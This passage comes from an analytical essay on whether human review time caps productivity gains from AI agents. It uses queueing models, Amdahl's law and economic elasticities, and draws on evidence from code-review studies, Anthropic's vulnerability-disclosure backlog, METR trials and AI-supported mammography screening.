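If each agent produces an item every 10 hours on average, eight agents keep the reviewer busy 80 percent of the time. In the exponential case, a ninth agent raises the amount of accepted work by an eighth but doubles the time to acceptance from 5 hours to 10. With eleven agents, the backlog grows by about four items in every 40-hour week for as long as they keep working. Under Amdahl's formula, gains level off as agents are added, but in a queueing model extra agents can delay each item, even if no agent needs extra attention.

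Variability can also cancel a saving in average time. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI, the person reviews a draft for half an hour, but 15 percent of the drafts contain an error that escapes review and takes hours to fix. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while its variability (c²) rises from 0.10 to 1.25. By their formula, when one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without. When nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the average wait is 3.1 hours with AI and 5 hours without, because a nearly overloaded team benefits far more from a saving in average time.

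Their model also predicts that reviewers will check less when they are busy. A minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so a reviewer who weighs that delay against the risk of missing an error will pass more drafts unread. In another example, risky drafts become more common, and the reviewer passes a draft unread if its chance of error is below 33 percent, up from 11 percent.

Spare capacity delays an overload but may not prevent one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines review load as the number of outputs times the review time for each, and calculates when that load will exceed capacity. If capacity is now 1.5 times the load, and the number of outputs grows 40 percent a year while review time per output and capacity each grow 10 percent, the overload begins after about 14 months.

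### The backlog of AI-found software flaws

Anthropic's search for security flaws is a large public example of work waiting for people. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs and reports the flaws it finds to their maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on November 2.

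| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic's higher count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. It adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The higher count is probably the better one, but it still covers only 12 percent of the reports.

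*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 of them. From then until November 2, Anthropic reported about 150 more flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23, so the number of unpatched reports nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

These numbers look like a queue far above 100 percent load, but they could have other explanations. Patches take time to write and test, so a burst of reports would leave a months-long backlog even if maintainers had plenty of time. Also, some reports need no patch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine.

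The evidence for a human bottleneck is better one stage earlier, where people check the candidates. Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of them by November, and Anthropic calls this human triage "the rate limiting step". In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced a way to bypass this step by letting maintainers sign up for reports that nobody has reviewed. This shifts work from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers, so the backlog moves to the next stage, as Goldratt's theory predicts. Curl's maintainers, facing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources, decided that month to accept less serious ones only as public issues.

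The number of duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. VulnCheck sees this as another harm of waiting, arguing that the longer findings sit, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that reports the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise is therefore evidence that Anthropic's models often find the same flaw twice, which also takes up reviewers' time.

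### Limiting work in progress

If the delay comes from a queue, a firm can shorten it by making agents stop. Osmani recommends what programmers call backpressure, in which the producer slows down to match the consumer, so the number of agents depends on how fast the person can review. Similarly, software teams that use the Kanban method cap the number of open items and start a new one only when another leaves. Test Double traces the method to a system that David Anderson built at Microsoft in 2004 and modeled on Goldratt's way of scheduling a factory.

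The next table again assumes eleven agents and one reviewer, whose review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour per item. All the agents pause whenever the number of items waiting or under review reaches the limit.

| Limit on items | Accepted per 40-hour week | Average hours to acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 35 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 38 | 6.3 |
| None | 40 | Grows without limit |

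A limit of five reduces the firm's throughput by 13 percent because the reviewer sometimes runs out of work, but items wait a couple of hours instead of weeks. A low limit suits work that goes out of date, such as changes to a program that other people are also editing. Osmani also advises reviewing about four agents' work in one sitting to avoid repeated interruptions, so the limit must be at least four.

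Little's law, a general result about queues, lets a manager estimate the delay without a model of arrivals. In a steady state, the average time an item spends in the system is the number of open items divided by the number accepted per day. With twenty open items and five acceptances a day, the average is four days. Halving the number of open items halves that time, as long as the reviewer stays busy.

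In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic commits to pacing its reports to what maintainers can absorb, and to trying to agree on a rate with a project before sending it a large number. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service for unreviewed reports as meant for projects that already keep up with verified ones.

The company is still looking for flaws, and there is a good case for continuing. Keeping an unreviewed candidate on a list takes almost no effort, and an attacker may find a flaw that nobody else looked for. The order of review matters more than the length of the list. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, but those ratings are little help in choosing what to read first if they apply to nearly everything. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings critical or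 high, compared with 51.3 percent for maintainers.

### Human work and agent work as economic complements

Queueing models require a firm to know its stages of work and how long each one takes. Economists often use a simpler description, in which output depends on two inputs. The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. It is zero for car bodies and wheels, because extra wheels can't replace a missing body, and infinite for two brands of identical screws.

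A production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, has the form

Output = (s × H^(−r) + (1 − s) × A^(−r))^(−1/r)

where H is human input, A is agent input, s is the weight on human input and the elasticity is 1/(1 + r). As *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) notes, the function becomes a harmonic mean when r = 1. If H stays at 1 and A rises to N, that mean is 1/(s + (1 − s)/N), which is Amdahl's formula. Amdahl's law therefore has the form of a CES function with an elasticity of 1/2.

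Other elasticities give very different ceilings for the same human weight of 0.1. As long as r is positive, the ceiling is s^(−1/r).

| Elasticity | Output with 9 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl) | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 6.6 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 7.2 | None |

Gustafson's formula, s + (1 − s)N, has the form of the opposite extreme, where elasticity is infinite, although his s is a share of a different total. The top row matters because *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of 0.25 for software.

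A ceiling of 2.2 would be far more discouraging than 10, but the lower figure depends on what people do with the time that agents free up. With H fixed at 1, the person still spends only 4 hours in every 40 specifying and checking. In the overlapping schedule, the person spends all 40 hours specifying and checking, which is how the firm gets ten times the throughput. If people can move their time freely between tasks, the ceiling is s^(−1/(1 − e)), where e is the elasticity between the tasks themselves. This gives Amdahl's ceiling of 10 when e is zero and about 22 when e is 0.25. Calculating a ceiling from an estimated elasticity therefore requires knowing whether the estimate held human effort fixed.

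Moving time between tasks can also make the elasticity hard to infer from current results. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* models researchers who divide their time between coding and other work and now produce eight times as much code. The estimated value of their work rises by a factor within 3 percent of 2.83 for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2, so two firms that report the same gain today could have entirely different maximum gains.

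Economists apply the same idea to whole economies. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls tasks "weak links" when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, because even infinite output of some tasks then leaves total output finite. Balsinde (2026), summarizing a talk on their work, reports that infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Amdahl's formula gives the same answer if those tasks are 2 percent of the economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For a single firm, the equivalent is shrinking s instead of adding agents.

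*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models the quality of work instead of its quantity. In the model, the qualities of all the tasks are multiplied together, and a worker whose tasks are partly automated uses the freed time to do the remaining ones better. For example, if a specification captures 80 percent of what a client wants and is carried out at 90 percent quality, the result is 0.72. If an agent takes over the execution at the same quality and the person uses the freed time to raise the specification to 95 percent, the result is 0.855, about 19 percent higher, even if the project finishes no sooner. Amdahl's formula omits this gain because it treats human work as a fixed number of hours.

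### Data that could tell the models apart

A firm with nine agents per person on its 40-hour projects could test these descriptions by doubling the number to 18. Amdahl's law predicts a third more accepted work. If the work already overlaps well, the person is the bottleneck and accepted work should not increase. A queueing model also predicts no lasting increase, but it predicts longer waits unless the agents pause.

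To tell a queue from a bottleneck, the firm would have to count accepted projects and also record when each agent finished, when the reviewer opened the work and when the reviewer accepted it. In a queue, the extra delay comes before the reviewer opens the work, and the review itself may get shorter as the reviewer hurries. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, by contrast, people spend longer on each piece and its quality improves.

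Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that review times rose after firms adopted AI agents. A queue would explain the increase. But reviewers also wrote more comments and asked for revisions more often, which suggests that the reviews themselves had become harder. Both explanations could be true.

Only the queueing model predicts that variability matters. If a firm divides its agents' work into pieces of similar size without changing the total review time, waits should get shorter. Amdahl's formula, the bottleneck formula and the CES function all predict no difference.

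The pattern of gains across generations of tools could help distinguish Amdahl's formula from a lower elasticity. In a blog post also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, muratbuffalo fits Amdahl's formula to Demirer and colleagues' estimates for three generations of coding tools, comparing the rise in saved code changes with the rise in software releases. The fitted parallel shares are 35, 32 and 36 percent, which would limit the speedup to about 1.5 times. Amdahl's law predicts a steady share like this. A single CES function with an elasticity of 0.25 gives shares of 42, 48 and 57 percent from the same figures. The steady fit favors Amdahl's formula only if the true share stayed the same, and it may well have grown, because newer tools can do more of the job.

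For the software flaws, someone could test whether maintainers are overloaded by using the patch dates that Anthropic publishes once a flaw's disclosure window closes. If they are, a given project should take longer to patch a flaw when it has many other reports open. If patches are slow for other reasons, such as testing, the number of open reports should make little difference.

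## Whether human time grows with the amount agents produce

Gustafson's reply to Amdahl, that taking on more work raises the ceiling on speedup, holds only if human time grows more slowly than the work. Liang expects the two to grow in proportion. Several large studies since 2025 bear on this, but most measure what people produced, and few measure the hours people spent checking it.

Output per person can rise for good or bad reasons. Suppose a team accepts 50 changes a week in 100 working hours, and a year later accepts 100 changes in the same 100 hours. Human time per change has fallen from two hours to one. The agents may be making fewer mistakes and needing less explanation, but the reviewers may also be approving half the changes unread, or the changes may have become smaller and less useful. Of these, only better agents would raise the limit on output without the firm giving up careful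 review or useful changes.

### Code review at about 700 firms

Chen and Stratton have the most direct evidence on review time. They use data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity, to compare firms that adopted AI coding agents at different times. If one firm adopts agents in March and another in September, subtracting the second firm's change in output over the summer from the first firm's gives an estimate of the agents' effect.

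This comparison works only if the two firms would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and trial periods delay adoption much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. A firm that rushed adoption because it had a large product to build would bias the result.

An update to the paper on November 14, 2026 changed some of the results. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarizes the new version. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode about the study from the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same sample of 720,542 developers.

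| | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

A resolved issue is a tracked piece of work whose code has gone into use, so it is much closer to finished output than a line of code is. The August version ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent in resolved issues, and the November estimate is slightly above 12 percent. The higher estimate may reflect better agents in the five extra months of data, but the set of firms also changed. In both versions, resolved issues rose much less than code did.

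In the August version, Chen and Stratton tested whether bigger issues could explain this. They trained a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction didn't change.

Reviews also took longer. In the November data, pull requests took 56.1 percent longer to get approved. They waited 59.9 percent longer for someone to open them, as one would expect in a queue. The review itself lasted 58.5 percent longer and involved 38.6 percent more comments, which suggests that the reviews were also harder.

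A review that stays open longer doesn't necessarily take more of the reviewer's working time. If each review had taken 58.5 percent more working time, and there were 35.7 percent more reviews, total reviewing time would have risen by 115 percent. Chen and Stratton estimate that it rose by only 43.4 percent. For the rest of the added time, the reviewer was probably waiting for the author to revise the code or doing something else.

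That 43.4 percent increase is the best available measurement of how checking time responds to agents. It is slightly more than the growth in pull requests and almost equal to the growth in lines of code. If reviewing time grows as output to the power *a*, then *a* is about 1.2 for pull requests and 1.0 for lines of code. Liang's model predicts roughly these values for checking, while Gustafson's reply holds only if *a* is well below 1. The inputs are estimates with margins of error, so the difference between 1.0 and 1.2 means little.

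Meanwhile, the time people spent coding fell by 22.7 percent. If coding had taken about two-thirds of the combined time before, the two changes would cancel out, and the firm would finish 13.7 percent more issues with the same human hours, which is 12 percent less human time per finished issue. That is a small gain compared with the 44 percent increase in the code engineers produced.

AI review tools hadn't changed this by August 2026. According to Woodruff, 79.1 percent of the firms had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. People who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews, so a firm could not easily have cleared the backlog by hiring.

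Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review doesn't speed up, output rises 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off at about 1.6 times its starting level. If review accelerates as fast as coding, output rises 341.4 percent, to 4.4 times its starting level. Woodruff worries that managers will see this gap and speed up review by having one model approve another's work. Time to approval would fall just as it would if people had learned to review faster.

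Woodruff points out that firms that pay to monitor their engineers may be more disciplined than most. Agents were also fairly new to these firms, and a team that still reviews every pull request as it did before it had agents will spend more time reviewing as pull requests increase. The estimate therefore applies to how checking time grows under ordinary review practices, which firms can change.

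### Three generations of coding tools

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because those from the same year might have been using AI privately.

The tools belong to three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work alone and then submit a pull request. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a published version of the software.

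| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228.2% | 35.9% | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| Interactive agents | 741.3% | 109.1% | 65.5% | 20.3% |
| Autonomous agents | 658.3% | 33.6% | 71.8% | Not measured |

Together, the three generations raised commits by about 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues derive their elasticity of 0.25 from how the gains shrink between stages. Their formula assumes that human effort at the later stages stays fixed, though they acknowledge that developers would in practice shift time to those stages.

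Applying Amdahl's law to the same table gives the accelerated share of about a third that muratbuffalo found. Suppose a tool speeds up a share p of the work by a factor k and leaves the rest alone. The overall speedup is S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k), and solving for p gives

p = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the growth in commits, S is the growth in releases, and p is the share of the work that the tool speeds up. For autocomplete, k is 1.359 and S is 1.102, so p = 0.0926/0.2642, or 35 percent. For interactive agents, k is 2.091 and S is 1.203, so p = 0.1687/0.5218, or 32 percent. If a tool made that share of the work instantaneous, the overall speedup would be 1/(1 − p), which is 1.54 for autocomplete and 1.48 for interactive agents.

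The two generations agree strikingly well, but this depends on using commits to measure the step that AI accelerates. Lines of code or pull requests would be equally reasonable measures, and they give different results.

| Measure of the accelerated step | Autocomplete: share | Autocomplete: ceiling | Interactive agents: share | Interactive agents: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 13% | 1.2 | 19% | 1.2 |
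| Commits | 35% | 1.5 | 32% | 1.5 |
| Pull requests | 93% | 15 | 43% | 1.7 |

The release figures are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for autocomplete runs from about 2 to 18 percent, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4 even if the commit figure were exact. For interactive agents, the ceiling could be from 1.3 to 1.6. A tool that helps with reviewing or releasing would increase p, so 1.5 is not a limit on what AI can do for software.

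The gains also varied widely between developers. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217 percent more commits, while the most active quarter made 62 percent more. Because the averages weight every developer equally, they overstate the rise in total output. Claude Code users published 29.2 percent more releases, but users of OpenAI's Codex published only 0.2 percent more despite making 94 percent more commits. The tools may differ in quality or attract different people.

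Some of the increase could reflect busy periods, since people may adopt a tool when they have a lot to do. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that don't use AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, showed no lasting rise in commits, while those who began using Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed a lasting rise of 23 percent. Even if busyness caused the whole Docker effect, most of the 109 percent rise for interactive agents would remain.

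Demirer and colleagues measured what developers produced but not the hours they worked. Their model assumes that each unit of agent output needs a fixed amount of human review, though better tools can reduce that amount. The study supports the idea of a human bottleneck, but it can't be used to test whether review time must grow in proportion to output.

### Output per person at Anthropic

The increases at Anthropic are far larger. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the company's study of its own workforce, reports that engineers made 5.1 times as many commits per person as in December 2025. In the research organization, interactive agents worked 19 hours for every employee hour in August, about three times the company-wide ratio of 6. The hour ratios count agents' running time, add up the hours of agents that work in parallel, and assume that every employee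 works 40 hours a week.

Anthropic tripled in size within a year, and its revenue rose sharply, so output might have grown without agents. To separate the effect of agents from that of company growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who began using agents with 74 who had not, following both groups over time. Adopters' code output rose considerably after they started. But the researchers acknowledge that the timing of adoption wasn't random, and an engineer may well begin using agents when a code-heavy project starts.

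The amount of code produced may also overstate progress. Another of Anthropic's measures shows that the amount of code a typical engineer merges each day rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The State of AI notes Anthropic's own caution that lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Commits can rise fivefold even if the human time spent specifying and checking them grows in proportion. Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 percent of the week specifying and checking and the rest writing code. If agents take over all the writing, the engineer can handle five times as many commits without specifying or checking each one any faster. This is Amdahl's law with s = 0.2. A 5.1-fold rise is possible in this way if specifying and checking took no more than 19.6 percent of the week in December 2025.

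That seems low. An engineer who spent one day a week in meetings would have had four days for everything else, so specifying and checking could have taken at most 16 percent of the week. By December, Anthropic's engineers had been delegating work to Claude Code for most of a year, so they were probably already spending more than 16 percent of their time on specifying and checking. Human time per commit has therefore probably fallen, though by less than four-fifths. The commits could also have become smaller.

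### How much of the output people read

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take employees, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Hochstein gives the results by department.

| Department | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
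| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

Engineers can't be reading all of the output, because that would take more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through 9 percent of it. For non-technical staff as a whole, reading everything would take about half the working week, which is possible but unlikely because they have other things to do.

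Much of this text, such as an agent's notes to itself or a draft it later replaced, probably doesn't need to be read. But reading even one word in twenty would take an engineer 21 hours a week. Reading time at Anthropic clearly doesn't grow in proportion to what agents write, and engineers there must be choosing what to look at or relying on something other than reading.

Some of their work is now what the study calls meta-work, which includes writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning work for other agents and building dashboards to monitor them. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10 to 22 percent, and Hochstein notes that it was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29 percent. One example is building an agent that sorts requests from other agents. An engineer spends time building it once and saves time repeatedly, so human time could come to grow more slowly than output.

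The rise in meta-work from 10 to 22 percent of sessions isn't evidence that this has worked. A program classified the sessions from one-line summaries, and their share doesn't measure hours. If the number of sessions also grew, the amount of meta-work more than doubled.

The median employee also spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Some of the increase comes from the company's growth and its hiring of non-technical staff, but technical employees who manage nobody also spend 16 percent more. They may be using the time to decide what the agents should do. If so, it is specification time that records of Claude sessions don't include.

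### Whether idle agents matter

Agents in interactive sessions at Anthropic spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time waiting for a person. The summary above Quiroz-Gutierrez's article calls this figure a share of delays, but the article and PyTorchKR both give it as a share of session time.

Even so, the idle share is a fraction of the time the work takes with agents, not without them, so it can't be used as s in Amdahl's formula. A high idle share means that adding agents or speeding them up will help little from here on, but it doesn't measure how much agents have already helped.

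A model does no computing while it waits for an answer, so a waiting agent costs almost nothing. An engineer's time costs perhaps $100 an hour, so a firm should prefer to keep several agents waiting for the engineer than to have the engineer wait for an agent. An idle factory machine is a misleading comparison because someone has paid for it whether or not it runs.

Waiting causes harm when the work is urgent and the person doesn't know it. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed when they need help opening a juice box as when they have cut a finger. Hochstein connects this to a long-standing problem in automation research, that a machine can interrupt people sensibly only if it can detect what they are doing. Agents that accurately ranked their own requests by urgency could remove much of the harm even if the idle share stayed at 80 percent.

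### METR's measurements of working time

In METR's 2025 trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. According to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, they took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Because the developers worked alongside the AI, the 19 percent increase is close to a direct measurement of the change in human time per task.

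The tools in that trial are nearly two years old, so the result is no guide to agents in late 2026. The trial also covers people working on one task at a time, which leaves out any gain from running several agents at once. It is still useful for showing how badly the developers misjudged the effect. Much of the evidence that AI saves human time comes from asking people, and the developers' answers in this trial were wrong about the direction of the effect.

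METR's 2026 follow-up could not reliably measure how large the gains had become, partly because the tasks developers held back from the study probably included some where AI helped most.

METR has also estimated time savings from records of its own staff's work with Claude Code. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model estimates from these records how long the tasks would have taken without it. For one employee in January 2026, the lines of code committed each day explained about 46 percent of the variation in the estimates (a correlation of roughly 0.68), so the estimates track output, but loosely. The study also did not separately check whether the model correctly identified which parts of a task had succeeded, and counting failed work as finished would exaggerate the savings.

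This kind of estimate is a good measure of how much work agents took over, but it is unreliable for checking time because a person and their colleagues may review the work later, outside the session.

### Why output per person rose

Skipped checks would be the simplest explanation for rising output, and there is some evidence of them. Anadea's *Software Development Bottlenecks* cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which the share of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose by 31.3 percent and the wait for a first review rose by 156.6 percent. Anadea and Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, both have a commercial interest in bottlenecks, and the first figure is hard to interpret without the starting share. If 20 percent of pull requests went unreviewed before, 26 percent would now. If the number of pull requests also rose by 35.7 percent, as it did at Chen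 and Stratton's firms, reviewers would still be handling 25 percent more of them than before.

The firms Chen and Stratton studied don't fit this explanation well, because their reviewers worked more and commented more. Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of code by approving it without much thought, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. The number of reported bugs per developer didn't change significantly, though the paper has no data on outages.

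At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues compared code by agents with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the program. Engineers deleted or reversed the two kinds equally often. If they were accepting agents' work carelessly, they would probably have to undo more of it. But overworked engineers might check both kinds badly, and mistakes stay in the code if nobody notices them.

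The case that extra output is worth less is stronger. Demirer and colleagues studied four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share never attract even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Either way, counting apps would overstate what AI has added so far.

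Some of Anthropic's measures are harder to inflate than commits. Its lawyers processed more contracts, and its sales staff closed more deals per person. A customer has to agree to each deal. But demand for the company's products was growing quickly at the same time, which would raise sales per person even if nobody used an agent.

There is also evidence that people need less time to get the same work done. At Anthropic, staff intervened less often per session in late 2025, while Claude succeeded more often on their hardest tasks. The higher success rate suggests that staff intervened less because the agents had improved, not because staff were neglecting them. These figures don't include the time people spent reviewing the finished work.

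For ordinary firms, the measurements so far support the argument for a ceiling. Checking time grew about as fast as code, and finished output grew by much less. But the measurements don't support Liang's stronger claim that the proportion must hold however work is organized. Anthropic's engineers probably spend less time per commit than they did a year ago. Part of that reduction is likely a real saving, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

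The saving in human time is easiest to believe when people can check a result instead of reading everything an agent produced. The State of AI describes an agent at Anthropic that worked on its own and shipped more than 800 fixes while one engineer supervised. The engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, though METR's trial gives some reason to doubt such estimates. But the engineer could see, without reading all the changes, that the error rate the fixes were meant to reduce had fallen by a factor of a thousand.

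## Whether checking can be cut without letting more errors through

An engineer who sees an error rate fall by a factor of a thousand knows that an agent's fixes worked. Most delegated work produces no such number, so a firm that checks less may finish sooner but accept more mistakes. Amdahl's law can't represent those extra mistakes because it covers only time, and a program should give the same answer on 36 processors as on one.

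### Speedup at equal quality

A speedup is meaningful only if the faster method produces work that is equally good. One way to allow for quality is to count only the items that are right:

Speedup per correctly accepted item = (T₀/q₀) / (T₁/q₁)

T₀ is the time per accepted item before agents, and q₀ is the share of those items that are correct. T₁ and q₁ are the same quantities with agents.

With unlimited agents, dropping the final check on the 40-hour project cuts the time from 4 hours to 2. Suppose that a person working alone gets 95 percent of such projects right, and that agents match that rate with the check but get only 80 percent right without it.

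| | Speedup | Speedup per correctly accepted project | Speedup including repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the check | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Without the check | 20 | 16.8 | 4.2 |

The middle column still makes dropping the check look better than it is, because it treats a wrong project as merely missing. Without the check, 4 out of 20 accepted projects are wrong instead of 1, and clients may already be relying on them. The last column adds an assumed 40 hours for repairing each wrong project, including those by the person working alone. Dropping the check then makes the firm slower, and would save time only if a repair took less than about 13 hours.

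### Fewer readings of each mammogram

The best evidence that people can safely check less comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial there randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

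| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that reading work fell by 44.3 percent in an interim analysis of 80,033 women and by 44.2 percent in the full trial. That is a speedup of 1.8 with no sign of lower quality. The speedup per cancer found is 2.3, but some of the extra cancers found might never have harmed anyone. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths.

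*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90 percent of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. If the rest went to two, the average fell from 2 readings to 1.1, and this 45 percent reduction accounts for the saving. The trial came close to the method's maximum speedup of 2, since a radiologist still reads every mammogram and the number of readings can at most be halved.

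Going further would mean leaving some mammograms to the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 2 percent fewer cancers than standard reading, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 percent fewer to 4 percent more.

Equal quality is hard to establish when errors are rare. The Swedish rates correspond to roughly 82 cancers found between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.65 to 1.18, so even with 106,000 women the researchers could not rule out an 18 percent increase. They had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20 percent. A firm that completes 500 projects a year could not detect a change that small.

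The AI in these trials is a decision aid that assesses an image and takes no action. Radiologists read one standard kind of image, and many of the cancers they miss are found within two years. An agent's work is usually more varied, and its mistakes may never be discovered.

### Checking an agent's finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and leaves a trace, a record of its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

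In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Three of those participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing the trace. Participants caught 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They took longer with the list. The tasks also differed between designs, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who missed an error often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

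For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list and tested it against the ordinary trace with 12 new participants. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and average ratings in the paper.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
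| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people find more errors. The two extra correct judgments were about right answers that two people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace. Participants were 5 percent faster overall and 15 percent faster when they caught an error, but with so few people, either difference could be due to chance. Their confidence rose most when they had missed an error, and this was the only effect whose 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero, though only just.

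The total time per correct answer accepted was 508 seconds with the ordinary trace and 443 seconds with the new display, a speedup of 1.15. About a third of the accepted answers were wrong in both cases, but a firm that judged checking by its reviewers' speed and confidence would conclude that it had improved.

These results do concern agents, but only on short questions with a definite answer. Everyday checking may well be worse. Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, but several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in ordinary life.

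### Working with a stronger model

If people can't reliably catch an agent's mistakes, they might still improve its work in other ways. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomized trial at Yale with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay for that task.

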